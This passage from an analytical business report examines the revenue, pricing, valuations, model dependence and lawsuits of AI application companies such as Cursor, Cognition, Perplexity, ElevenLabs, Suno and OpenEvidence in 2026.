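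OpenAI's stated reason was that it did not trust the new owner. It wrote that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. Distillation is a worry for a company that supplies models to a tool like Cursor, because huge amounts of the models' output pass through the customer's systems. If the customer also trains models, it can use that output to build a competitor.

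OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a competitor of Codex. But it had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, including while both sold coding agents, so competition from Cursor alone had not been enough to end the arrangement. The difference in August was that Cursor's owner also developed models and was run by a man who had sued OpenAI.

Something similar had happened in June 2025, when Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. In both cases, the supplier acted when a competing model developer bought, or seemed about to buy, its customer. An application company can therefore lose access to a model without having done anything wrong, and its choice of buyer can make that more likely.

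The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Grok Build now has the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). The deal includes stronger protections around the use of the models and their output, which was OpenAI's main concern in August. Reuters also describes the agreement as a reversal in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

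Because of the reversal, we don't know how much Cursor would have lost. Customers could have switched to Claude or Grok in the same menu, or connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI's standard prices, as Constantin notes. The second option would have kept them in the editor, but they would have paid OpenAI directly for the model, so that money wouldn't have counted as Cursor's revenue.

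### Cognition's latest valuation

A funding round of more than $3 billion, announced on 3 December 2026, valued Cognition at $78 billion. This replaced the September valuation of $48 billion, which appears in Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's November list. The December round was Cognition's third of the year. The first, in May, raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation, according to *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* (Rojas, 2026).

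Cognition's valuation tripled mainly because its revenue nearly tripled. Investors paid about 53 times annualized revenue in May and again in September (Dina, 2026, *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*). In December they paid about 56 times. These multiples are extremely high for any company and make sense only if Cognition keeps growing very fast.

Cognition wants some of that growth to come from security. It says about 20% of Devin's sessions now involve security work, and that the number of security scans has grown fivefold in two months. It has also launched Devin Bots, agents that permanently look after one area of a company's software instead of doing one job at a time. For example, a bot might keep an Android app in step with the iPhone version. Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers. Cognition published these figures while announcing a funding round, so they probably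 show its business at its best. The page for The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* includes a less flattering headline, "Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn".

Investors now value Cognition at $18 billion more than SpaceX paid for Cursor, although Cognition has less than a third of the revenue Cursor was bringing in by September. This is partly because SpaceX fixed its price in April, when $60 billion was about 30 times Cursor's reported run rate. By the time the deal closed, that price was only about 13 times the run rate.

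## What do Perplexity and ElevenLabs sell, and how did each pass $500 million?

Perplexity sells AI search and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. ElevenLabs sells computer-generated speech and agents that talk to a company's customers on the phone. Both companies started in 2022 and passed $500 million in annualized revenue around April 2026, a few weeks before the ranking came out. Perplexity rents most of the models behind its product, as Cursor and Cognition do, while ElevenLabs trains its own voice models.

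### How Perplexity answers a question

A language model on its own is a poor search engine. Keeping it up to date through training is expensive, and it sometimes produces false statements that sound right, as Contrary Research notes.

Perplexity gets around this by searching the web first. Suppose someone asks which cities have a direct night train to Vienna this winter. Perplexity's software turns the question into search queries, fetches matching web pages and picks out the relevant passages. It sends the question and these passages to a language model, which writes a short answer with links to the pages it drew on, so the user can check the railway's timetable. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

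The answer can still be wrong, because the search may turn up last year's timetable or the model may misread the current one. People who click on the links can catch such mistakes more easily.

Perplexity's first version took the top results from Microsoft's Bing and passed them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to *Perplexity*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' revenue. Using these services, which anyone could pay for, let Perplexity launch quickly without its own crawler (a program that collects web pages) or search index. It later adapted open-weight models from Mistral and Meta to write its summaries. Customers can now also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and open-weight ones from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

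A product built on technology rented from other companies is easy to copy. Asplund's *Perplexity at $148M/year* reports that every major model developer offered search with citations by mid-2025.

### Perplexity's agents, prices and customers

Perplexity responded with products that carry out tasks as well as find information. Comet, a web browser it launched in July 2025, can shop, summarise social media feeds and send emails for the user. Computer, released in February 2026, handles longer tasks and can use up to 19 models in parallel. A user might ask it to compare ten suppliers, put their prices in a spreadsheet and draft an email to the cheapest.

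A job like that needs far more computing power than a search, so Perplexity charges for it in credits. Basic search is free up to a limit. The Pro plan costs $20 a month and Max costs $200. Max subscribers get 10,000 credits a month to spend on Computer and pay extra once they run out. Companies pay $40 a month per employee for the basic business plan and $325 for the top one, which includes 15,000 credits. Perplexity tried advertising but dropped it for fear that ads would make people trust the answers less.

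Most of Perplexity's more than 100 million monthly users pay nothing. Even $1 billion in annual revenue would be at most $10 per user. Many users came through free offers. In July 2025, the Indian phone company Airtel began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro. Perplexity's monthly users in India rose from about 2.6 million to a peak of 22 million that October, then fell to nearly 14 million by July 2026. Sacra reports that Indian app revenue rose by about 60% as the first free years ran out. Some of that increase may come from automatic renewals.

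Perplexity's paying customers are richer and older than AI customers in general. Consumer Edge's *Is Perplexity's agentic bet starting to pay off* uses consumer transaction data and finds that people with incomes of at least $150,000 account for nearly 47% of spending on Perplexity. People aged 45 and over also make up an unusually large share.

### The 50% jump in March 2026

Perplexity's ARR rose 50% in one month, to more than $450 million in March 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Perplexity monthly revenue jumps 50% in pivot from search to AI agents*. The article credits Computer and the move to usage-based pricing. Before that, ARR had taken two years to grow from $16 million to $305 million.

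Perplexity's monthly revenue rose from about $25 million to $37.5 million. About 67,000 Pro subscribers, fewer than one in a thousand of Perplexity's users, could have produced the whole increase by switching to Max, which costs an extra $180 a month.

There were good reasons to doubt that the increase would last. The Financial Times warns that usage-based revenue is more volatile than subscriptions and harder to compare with earlier months. People may also have spent a lot out of curiosity about a new product, with some encouragement from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a Perplexity investor. At Nvidia's conference in March, he urged the audience to subscribe to Computer and pay the maximum. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied that spending had no upper limit, the Financial Times reports.

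Some of the growth may also have come from existing customers paying more for the same use. Perplexity had cut the $20 plan from unlimited use to 200 searches a day and 20 long research reports a month, according to Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*. This pushed heavy users towards the $200 plan if they wanted to keep doing the same amount of research.

Later figures show no drop in Perplexity's revenue. Sacra estimates it at $500 million for April. It was above $750 million by August, according to *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. In mid-November, Perplexity's chief executive said it had just passed $1 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026).

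Perplexity grew by about 10% a month from March to November. Sacra's estimates for the second half of 2025 imply about 8% a month. Growth was slightly faster after the launch than before it, which suggests that March was not a one-off.

Perplexity also beat its own forecasts. While raising money at a $9 billion valuation in late 2024, it told investors to expect annualized revenue of $127 million at the end of 2025 and $656 million at the end of 2026, according to The Information. It ended 2025 at about $232 million, by Sacra's estimate, and passed the 2026 forecast at least four months early.

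So demand for the agents has lasted for eight months. It is less clear whether the same customers keep paying. An executive told the Financial Times that revenue retention was "strong" but gave no number. If many customers try Computer for two months and leave, Perplexity can keep growing only by finding replacements. Nearly all the figures come from Perplexity itself, though separate data from Consumer Edge do show a spike in spending growth in March.

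### Voices, phone agents and music from ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs' original product turns text into speech. This is harder than it seems, because the same words can need different delivery. For example, the meaning of "I never said she took it" changes depending on whether the speaker stresses "I", "said" or "she".

A speech model learns such patterns from many hours of recordings and their transcripts. Given new text, it generates audio with the pauses, stress and pitch likely in that context. A short recording of a person steers the output towards that person's voice. ElevenLabs can clone a voice from a minute or less of audio, according to Sacra's *ElevenLabs*. Customers can also add tags to the text to ask for a whisper or a sigh.

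ElevenLabs' buyers are mainly people and companies that publish things, including video makers, the publisher HarperCollins, the Washington Post and the games company Paradox Interactive. Spotify lets authors make audiobooks with ElevenLabs' voices. ElevenLabs charges by the amount of text, with 10,000 free characters a month and creator plans from $22. It has added pay-as-you-go plans, according to Stripe, which handles its billing.

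The second product, ElevenAgents, answers calls for businesses. If a customer rings a shop to return a pair of shoes, the agent repeats three steps for each thing the customer says:

1. A speech recognition model turns the customer's words into text.
2. A language model reads the text, looks up the order in the shop's systems and writes a reply.
3. The speech model reads the reply aloud.

All of this has to happen within about a second, or the customer will start talking again. ElevenLabs makes the models for the first and third steps. It pays the AI labs for language models (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*).

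Companies buy ElevenAgents to cut call-centre costs. Sacra estimates that voice agents in general cost about 70% less than people for support calls and bookings. The payments company Klarna uses an ElevenLabs agent as the first point of contact for phone support in the US, where it has 35 million customers. A Czech deployment takes about 5,000 calls a day and resolves about 85% of them without human help.

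The agents now handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, according to ElevenLabs (2026). ARR from the agents has also more than tripled, and business customers bring in 55% of the company's revenue.

ElevenLabs does not give the agents' ARR in dollars, but its total revenue sets a rough upper limit. Based on Sacra's estimates for nearby months, the total grew by about $250 million between February and September. If the agents' ARR tripled and accounted for all of that growth, it rose from $125 million to $375 million. It could be much higher only if sales of the other products fell. The agents could therefore be more than half of the business by now, or much less.

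Music is the newest of the three. A customer describes a song, and ElevenLabs' model produces it with vocals and instruments. Users have made nearly 14 million songs since August 2025. The intended buyers include brands and advertising agencies that need music they can use without a copyright claim. ElevenLabs cut some music prices by up to half in May 2026 to attract more of them. It has not published its music revenue.

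### ElevenLabs' path to $500 million

ElevenLabs reached $100 million in ARR in about autumn 2024. DigitalToday quotes its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, as saying this took 20 months from the company's founding in 2022. But Dina reports that in Paris in July 2026, he counted the 20 months from the release of its first human-sounding model in early 2023. He said ARR then took ten months to reach $200 million and another five to reach $300 million.

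The second version fits the other evidence better, because ten months after autumn 2024 is summer 2025, and ElevenLabs passed $200 million around September 2025, when it published *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation*.

DigitalToday reports that ElevenLabs' revenue was $330 million at the end of 2025, while ElevenLabs (2026) later gave $350 million. The company passed $500 million within the first four months of 2026, growing 43% to 52% depending on the starting figure, about as fast as the other 32 companies as a group. It attributes the growth to businesses using voice agents. Perplexity's revenue more than doubled over the same period.

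| Date | Perplexity | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $63 million | About $100 million |
| Mid-2025 | $148 million (June) | About $200 million (summer) |
| End of 2025 | $232 million | $330–350 million |
| March 2026 | Above $450 million | About $450 million |
| April 2026 | About $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Summer 2026 | Above $750 million (August) | About $600 million (June) |
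| November 2026 | Above $1 billion | About $700 million |

Perplexity and ElevenLabs had almost the same revenue in spring 2026, but the gap between them has since widened. ElevenLabs grew about 9% a month until June, then only about 3% a month over the next five months, from $600 million to $700 million. Those two revenue figures are rounded estimates from Sacra. If the real ones were $580 million and $740 million, growth would have been about 5% a month, still a clear slowdown.

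This is a little surprising, because the agents were growing quickly in those months. Older products, such as voices for video makers, may have stopped growing or shrunk. Businesses may also sign contracts in large batches, in which case a few slow months wouldn't mean much.

### Investors in the two companies

ElevenLabs raised $500 million in February 2026 at an $11 billion valuation, in a round led by Sequoia Capital, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026). Its valuation doubled to $22 billion in September, according to Dina's *‘Let our people share in some of the value’: ElevenLabs hits $22bn* (2026).

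The September deal was a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from people who already own them. Employees and earlier investors sold $300 million of shares, and ElevenLabs received none of the money. Staniszewski said the sale would help the company hire and keep researchers while competing with larger AI companies. ElevenLabs had more than 800 employees by then, up from 530 in May.

Investors valued ElevenLabs at 33 times its revenue in September 2025, about 30 times in February 2026 and a little under 35 times in September 2026. Because the multiple changed little, the company's valuation rose mainly through higher sales, as Cognition's did.

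Investors valued Perplexity at $20 billion in September 2025, more than 100 times its annualized revenue, which was probably around $190 million. In August 2026 it was negotiating a round at more than $30 billion, about 40 times its revenue at the time, according to 虎嗅网. Its revenue had roughly quadrupled while the proposed valuation was only about 50% higher, so much of the growth that investors paid for in 2025 has now happened. Sacra's November profile still lists $20 billion as the latest valuation.

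Nvidia was in talks to join that round. It had first considered spending billions of dollars to license some of Perplexity's technology and hire some of its staff, much as Google did with Windsurf. *Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that Nvidia would be funding a company that buys its chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, doesn't consider this circular. But because Nvidia sells to Perplexity, its investment would be a weaker sign of Perplexity's value than the same amount from an investor with nothing to sell the company.

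Both companies may soon go public, which would take them out of the ranking. In June, Srinivas planned to list Perplexity in 2028, regardless of what happened with Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings (The Straits Times, *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports*, 2026). By November, he thought 2027 was possible (Dobler, *Srinivas*, 2026). ElevenLabs wants to be ready to list by early 2029.

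### Dependence on suppliers who are also competitors

If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped supplying both companies, ElevenLabs could still sell its voices, but Perplexity would have to rely entirely on other models, and its answers and agents would probably get worse.

Perplexity has some protection because choosing among models is part of its product, so it can switch between them more easily than most companies can. Someone close to the company told the Financial Times that it sends each request to the most efficient model for the task, such as one for writing and another for reasoning. It also buys access to many models through Microsoft's cloud, under a three-year, $750 million deal from January 2026. But a cloud contract may not help if a model developer objects to a particular customer, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

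Open-weight models are the safer fallback, because a supplier can't withdraw a model that Perplexity has already downloaded. Perplexity belongs to a group Nvidia formed around its Nemotron open models. 虎嗅网 argues that moving to Nemotron would make Perplexity's valuation more secure. That depends on whether the models are good enough for the agent work that brought in the new revenue.

Perplexity's biggest problem in search is that its competitors give away something similar. Google shows AI answers above its ordinary results and makes its money from advertising, so it doesn't need anyone to pay $20 a month. ChatGPT can also search the web. Perplexity has to be noticeably better to charge for an answer, which is difficult when its competitors include the companies that make its models.

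Agents gave Perplexity another product to sell but also put it in closer competition with its suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents that do office work, so Perplexity now has the same cost disadvantage as Cursor and Cognition. In its favor, Computer can combine models from different developers in one job.

ElevenLabs relies less on other companies' models than Perplexity does, but its reliance is growing. Its own models are enough to narrate an audiobook, but a phone agent also needs a language model, so its fastest-growing product is the one that depends most on other companies. That dependence is probably still milder than Perplexity's, because several cheaper models could handle a task like a shoe return.

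The larger danger for ElevenLabs is that a competitor's voices become good enough. Futurum Group's *ElevenLabs Hits $500M ARR* notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all expanding their voice tools. All three already sell cloud services to many of the businesses that ElevenLabs wants as customers. Google has also been deepening a cloud partnership with ElevenLabs while hiring people from smaller voice companies, according to The Next Web (2026).

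Since 2024, OpenAI has sold developers a model that takes in speech and replies in speech. The model does all three steps of a phone call at once, so a business that uses it doesn't need a separate speech model, which is the part ElevenLabs does best. Sacra thinks the large companies treat audio as a side project, but it underrates OpenAI by citing it as an example of one without a dedicated voice product.

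ElevenLabs also faces pressure from cheaper specialists. Sacra reports that it costs about five times as much per minute as Cartesia, a smaller competitor. Businesses often combine speech recognition from one company with voices from another, which makes it easy to replace the most expensive part. ElevenLabs has responded by selling all the parts together, which is more convenient for customers but also makes it harder for them to leave.

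### Lawsuits over Perplexity's answers and agents

Publishers including the New York Times and Encyclopaedia Britannica have sued Perplexity, accusing it of "illegally copying" their work. Perplexity denies wrongdoing. In April 2026, the Financial Times mentioned no ruling in these cases.

The dispute is about how Perplexity uses articles. To answer a question about a news story, its software has to fetch articles and pass their text to a model, and the answer may repeat some of the wording. Nobody owns the facts in an article, so Perplexity has a better defence when it restates them in new words and links to the source. The publishers have a stronger case when an answer stays close to the original text, or gives readers so much of it that they have no reason to visit the site.

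Losing could be expensive, because US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes. For a hypothetical 1,000 articles, the maximum would be $150 million, or nearly two months of Perplexity's revenue at its November level, though courts often award much less. A settlement could also require Perplexity to pay for content from then on, which would make every answer cost more.

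Some companies already pay to license content. Perplexity signed a licensing agreement with the photo agency Getty in October 2025. In November 2026, Apple announced deals with publishers including the Associated Press and the BBC so that its assistant Siri can use their reporting. As more of Perplexity's competitors buy licences, publishers can more easily argue that a market for licences exists and that Perplexity should pay too.

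In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its agents, accusing it of using Comet to get into customers' Amazon accounts without disclosing that a program was doing the shopping. Amazon argues that an agent has to identify itself and follow a site's rules. Perplexity responds that an agent acting for a user has the same permissions as the user, and that Amazon wants to dictate how people use AI assistants.

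A federal judge barred Comet's agent from Amazon's site while the case continued, but an appeals court paused the ban while it considered Perplexity's appeal. Sacra's profile, updated in November 2026, lists no later ruling.

This case may matter more for Perplexity's growth than the publishers' suits. Most large websites have rules against automated access, and if Amazon wins, they could also shut out agents or admit only those whose makers pay. Perplexity could still sell agents that write reports and spreadsheets, but shopping and booking would be much harder. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same rules, so Perplexity wouldn't necessarily lose customers to them.

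Perplexity also faces a privacy suit, which claims that it shared user data with Google and Meta without consent. It denies this as well.

Record labels sued ElevenLabs' competitors Suno and Udio in 2024 over the songs they used to train their music models. To avoid a similar dispute, ElevenLabs worked with the music distributor Believe and trained its current music model only on licensed recordings. ElevenLabs also sells a tool that can clone anyone's voice from a minute of audio, which makes it useful for fraud. US senators have asked the company how it prevents scams, and stricter rules could limit what it can sell.

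## What do the smaller companies in the group sell?

Most of the smaller companies sell one finished product to one kind of customer, such as songs for individuals, apps for people who can't program or medical answers for doctors. Suno, Midjourney, Lovable and xAI were in The Information's top ten in January 2026. OpenEvidence probably belongs to the group as well. No public source places Replit, Mistral, Harvey, Rogo or Hebbia in the group, so they appear here only for comparison.

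### Songs and pictures

Suno turns a written request, such as one for a cheerful country song about a daughter's dog, into a finished song within seconds. *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion* (Goldman, 2026) describes people setting group chats to music, which became a TikTok trend in spring 2026, and hospice patients leaving songs for their families. Many customers have no audience in mind. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, which invests in Suno, makes songs for her son.

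Suno sells subscriptions. On 25 February 2026, its chief executive announced 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in ARR, up from a reported $200 million in November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. The February figures work out to $12.50 a month per subscriber.

Newer figures are hard to find. CFi.CN's *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* (2026), published in late November, still gives about $300 million and more than 2 million subscribers. Wu Martin says Suno has grown fourfold since Menlo invested in autumn 2025, but Lazarus doesn't specify what grew. If revenue grew fourfold, Suno would have had about $800 million by July, more than ElevenLabs.

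The record labels' lawsuit could cost Suno far more than it earns. The labels first accused Suno of copying about 560 songs to train its models. In May 2026, Universal and Sony asked to add more than 61,000 songs. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for the added songs would be about $9.2 billion, close to the $9 billion that CFi.CN reports. Suno admits training on copyrighted recordings but argues that this is fair use under US law.

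Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Under that agreement, Suno is retiring all its earlier models and replacing them with ones it developed with Warner, BMG and Believe (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). The switch makes future lawsuits less likely but doesn't settle Universal's and Sony's claims about the old models.

Midjourney sells pictures and short videos made from written descriptions, mostly to artists, designers and hobbyists. Its plans cost $10 to $120 a month, according to *Midjourney Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on the software directory Tools.us.org. The plans differ mainly in how much fast processing time they include. The cheapest has 3.3 hours a month and the $60 plan has 30. Customers on plans of $30 or more can also make unlimited images if they accept a longer wait.

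Midjourney's current revenue is unclear. The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6* reports that it had $200 million in revenue in 2023, with 40 employees and no outside investors. The company-data site Latka (2026) lists $300 million for 2024, from Forbes, and $500 million for May 2025. The $500 million figure is an outside estimate and is probably too high. Hwang doesn't list Midjourney among the four companies above $500 million, which suggests that The Information put its revenue below that level.

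In March 2026, The Information reported that Midjourney was profitable but faced stronger competition, especially from Google, and might have to accept venture capital for the first time. Its founder, David Holz, had promised version 8 of its model for the end of 2025, then January, then February, and users were still waiting for it on 11 March.

Smaller companies are still selling AI image tools after Google's entry into the market. *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Magnific, which also sells these tools, had passed $300 million in ARR by November 2026 and was considering its first outside funding. It isn't known whether Magnific is one of the other 32.

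### Apps from a written description

Lovable, a Swedish company, builds websites and apps for customers, most of whom can't write code. A yoga teacher might ask for a page where students can book classes and pay. A language model writes the code, and Lovable runs it and shows her the working page beside the chat. She can then ask for changes, such as a different colour or a waiting list, check the result and publish it.

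Unlike Cursor's customers, who can read the code and fix mistakes themselves, the yoga teacher can only describe what went wrong and ask again, and each request uses some of her monthly credits. Lovable therefore depends heavily on the quality of the models it rents.

Lovable announced $100 million in ARR in July 2025, eight months after its launch, and $200 million that November. Replit, a US company, sells a similar product but started in 2016 as an online editor for programmers. It released its AI agent in September 2024, and its annualized revenue grew from less than $3 million to $150 million in about a year. It sells subscriptions and charges extra according to how much work the agent does.

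### General models from xAI and Mistral

xAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot Grok and charges developers by use for access to the models behind it. In the six months before SpaceX bought it on 3 February 2026, it took in about $250 million and spent $2.5 billion more than it earned, according to Altss, which sells data about investors. Sales at that pace come to about $500 million a year.

If xAI was still growing, its revenue should have been above $500 million by May, but neither MediaPost nor Hwang lists it among the companies above that mark. This makes it more likely that The Information had dropped xAI from the ranking after the merger, though the Altss figure is too rough to confirm this.

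Midjourney's revenue may have been $400 million to $500 million, if xAI had $500 million and Lovable had $200 million to $300 million. In the January edition, the eight companies just below the two leaders had combined revenue of about $3.4 billion. Cursor, Cognition, ElevenLabs, Perplexity and Suno account for about $2.2 billion of that, leaving $1.2 billion for xAI, Lovable and Midjourney. The estimate is very uncertain because the eight companies' 9% share is rounded, and one percentage point equals about $380 million.

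Mistral, a French model developer, sells open-weight models to large companies such as Cisco and to European government agencies, according to MarketScale's *AI startups are proving they can build real businesses* (2026), which cites Forbes. A ministry can run such a model on its own servers, so it doesn't have to send confidential documents to an outside company. Customers pay Mistral for commercial licences, help adapting the models, or use of the models on Mistral's servers.

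Mistral is the type of company the ranking covers. You and Bye put its revenue below $1 billion, but we can't tell from that whether it made the list.

### OpenEvidence and advertising to doctors

OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. A doctor might ask which blood thinner is safest for an 80-year-old with weak kidneys and get a short answer with links to the studies behind it. OpenEvidence has agreements to use journals such as JAMA. Its co-founder Daniel Nadler says the chatbot doesn't give an answer when its confidence is low.

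OpenEvidence is free for doctors. Drug companies and medical device makers pay for short video ads that match what the doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. The ads cost $70 to $150 per thousand views, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM*. Advertisers accept such high prices because a doctor who starts prescribing an expensive drug can be worth thousands of dollars to its manufacturer.

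UpToDate, an older reference service that also has AI search, charges hospitals about $500 per user instead. OpenEvidence doesn't need hospital contracts, so it can spread from one doctor to the next. By early 2026, 757,000 doctors had signed up, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026). In October, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that two thirds of US doctors were using it.

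OpenEvidence's annualized revenue rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million a year later and $300 million in July 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence*. The July figure matches what a person involved in funding talks told The Information, according to PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026). If revenue grew steadily from the end of 2025 to July, it was about $230 million when the May ranking came out, enough to put OpenEvidence comfortably among the other 32 companies.

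OpenEvidence trains its own models. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company released three new models in September 2026, and that its Darwin model was the first to answer every question correctly on MedQA, a test made from medical exam questions. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and have one correct answer, whereas a doctor may leave out something important about a real patient. Stenlund reports growing doubts about whether the service is reliable enough for treatment decisions.

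The advertising also creates a problem, because the companies that pay OpenEvidence want to influence the decision the doctor is asking about. Even if the ads don't affect the answers, doctors have to trust that they don't.

### Could the ads bring in $1 billion?

OpenEvidence earned its $150 million at the end of 2025 from only a tenth of its ad space, DigitalToday reports, citing The Information. DigitalToday infers that selling the rest could bring in more than $1 billion a year. Ten times $150 million is $1.5 billion, but that calculation assumes advertisers would buy the other nine tenths at the same price.

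The numbers are also inconsistent. At the end of 2025, OpenEvidence was taking in about $12.5 million a month. Doctors held 18 million consultations with it that December, so it made about 69 cents per consultation. At $70 to $150 per thousand views, each ad view brings in 7 to 15 cents, so a doctor would have to see five to ten ads per consultation to produce 69 cents. If those ads filled only a tenth of the ad space, each consultation would have room for 50 to 100 ads, which is more than any doctor would tolerate.

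At least one of the figures must therefore not mean what it seems to. Advertisers may pay far more than $150 per thousand views to reach, say, cancer specialists. A single consultation may include many questions, each with its own ads. Or OpenEvidence may measure its ad space by the number of medical topics companies can sponsor. In that case, much of the unsold space could be for conditions that doctors treat with cheap generic drugs, which companies have little reason to advertise.

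Revenue of $1 billion also looks ambitious for OpenEvidence when compared with Doximity, a professional network for US doctors that earns most of its money from drug companies and hospitals. Sacra's *Ad-Funded Physician Adoption and Enterprise Expansion* uses Doximity as an example of the same business model at a larger scale. After more than a decade in business, Doximity had revenue of $570.4 million in the year to March 2025, and OpenEvidence would need almost twice that to reach $1 billion.

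Spread across 757,000 doctors, $1.5 billion would be about $2,000 per doctor each year, four times what UpToDate charges per user. Selling that much advertising could also drive doctors away. EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics* warned in 2025 that the ads might put users off, and UpToDate doesn't carry any.

OpenEvidence could still reach $1 billion in revenue, though its unsold ad space is a poor reason to expect that. Its revenue doubled in the seven months to July 2026 and would have to slightly more than triple from there. More doctors, more questions per doctor and higher ad prices could all contribute.

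### Software for lawyers and bankers

Harvey sells AI tools to law firms and companies' legal departments. Lawyers use them to research cases, draft documents and check contracts for unusual terms. The tools rely mostly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Harvey charges a subscription for each user. In August 2025, it announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR).

Harvey is probably one of the other 32, though no public source lists it. Harvey made its announcement during the six months in which DigitalToday counted 13 app developers passing $100 million.

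Rogo and Hebbia sell mainly to the finance industry. About 25,000 bankers and investors use Rogo for financial analysis, according to MarketScale. Hebbia's main product answers questions about large collections of documents and arranges the answers in a table. An investor could load 200 loan agreements, one per row, and add a column for the question "When does this loan fall due?" Hebbia then fills in each loan's due date, with a link to the passage it came from.

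There is less reason to include Hebbia and Rogo in the ranking. Hebbia had only about $13 million in ARR when it raised money in mid-2024. Rogo has 25,000 users and would need to earn $4,000 a year from each to reach $100 million, roughly the average for the lower part of the January list. That price is possible in finance, where firms pay far more for a Bloomberg terminal, but it would be expensive for a tool that competes with Anthropic's own products for bankers.

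The unnamed members could just as well include other companies, such as Gamma, which makes presentations with AI. MarketScale reports that Gamma had passed $100 million in annualized revenue with 50 employees by April 2026.

### How the businesses compare

| Company | Who pays | How it charges | Annualized revenue | Models | Among the other 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Individuals | Subscription | $300 million (February 2026) | Its own | Yes, in January |
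| Midjourney | Artists, designers and hobbyists | Subscription with limited fast processing | $300 million (annual revenue, 2024) | Its own | Yes, in January |
| Lovable | People who can't program | Subscription with credits | $200 million (November 2025) | Rented | Yes, in January |
| Replit | Programmers and people who can't program | Subscription plus use | $150 million (September 2025) | Mostly rented | Unconfirmed |
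| xAI | Individuals and developers | Subscription and use | About $500 million (around January 2026) | Its own | Yes, in January, but probably not in May |
| Mistral | Large companies and governments | Licences, services and use | Below $1 billion | Its own | Unconfirmed |
| OpenEvidence | Drug and device makers | Advertising | $300 million (July 2026) | Its own | Probably |
| Harvey | Law firms and legal departments | Subscription per user | $100 million (August 2025) | Mostly rented | Unconfirmed |

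Several of these figures are more than a year old, and those companies are probably much larger now, so the table can't be used to rank them today.

Growth is easier to compare once a company has passed $100 million in revenue, because almost any early success produces a high growth rate when revenue starts near zero. Lovable doubled its revenue from $100 million in four months, or about 19% a month. Suno grew by about 14% a month between November 2025 and February 2026. OpenEvidence grew by about 10% a month in the first half of 2026, but kept that up for longer. Midjourney seems to have been the slowest, growing by about 50% from 2023 to 2024.

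Except for Midjourney's, these rates are much higher than the estimated growth of the 28 companies outside the four largest, which was at most 20% over the whole six months. Companies tend to publish revenue figures when they have good news, so those with known figures are probably growing faster than the rest. Some of the unnamed companies may hardly have grown at all.

The companies that make music and pictures train their own models, while those that write code or work through legal documents mostly pay to use other companies' models. When Suno and Midjourney started, neither could have rented a model good enough to build a business on. Lovable and Harvey had little reason to train their own, because writing code and reading documents are among the things big general models do best. OpenEvidence trains its own models even though its work is mostly reading.

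Investors also value these businesses very differently. In June 2026, they valued Suno at 18 times revenue, based on its February figure. OpenEvidence's $15 billion valuation is 50 times revenue, based on its July figure. Suno's lawsuits probably explain part of the gap. Investors may also expect doctors' demand for medical answers to last longer than people's interest in making birthday songs.

### Do customers stay?

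Suno is the only one of these companies with detailed public figures on the share of customers who stay, and they come from a leaked investor pitch. About 25% of subscribers "remain after 30 days", according to a Billboard article carried by Radio X. From one week to the next, Suno keeps 78% of its subscribers and 39% of all its users.

The 25% probably doesn't mean that three quarters of all subscribers cancel every month. Suno grew from 1 million subscribers in November 2025 to 2 million in February 2026. With losses that heavy, it would have needed nearly 4 million new subscribers in about three months. The figure may cover only new subscribers, or it may count people who still make songs after a month, whether or not they still pay. The second reading fits the weekly number fairly well, since if 78% of subscribers come back each week, about 34% are still active after 30 days.

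Suno also chose to show these numbers to investors, so it presumably thought they looked good.

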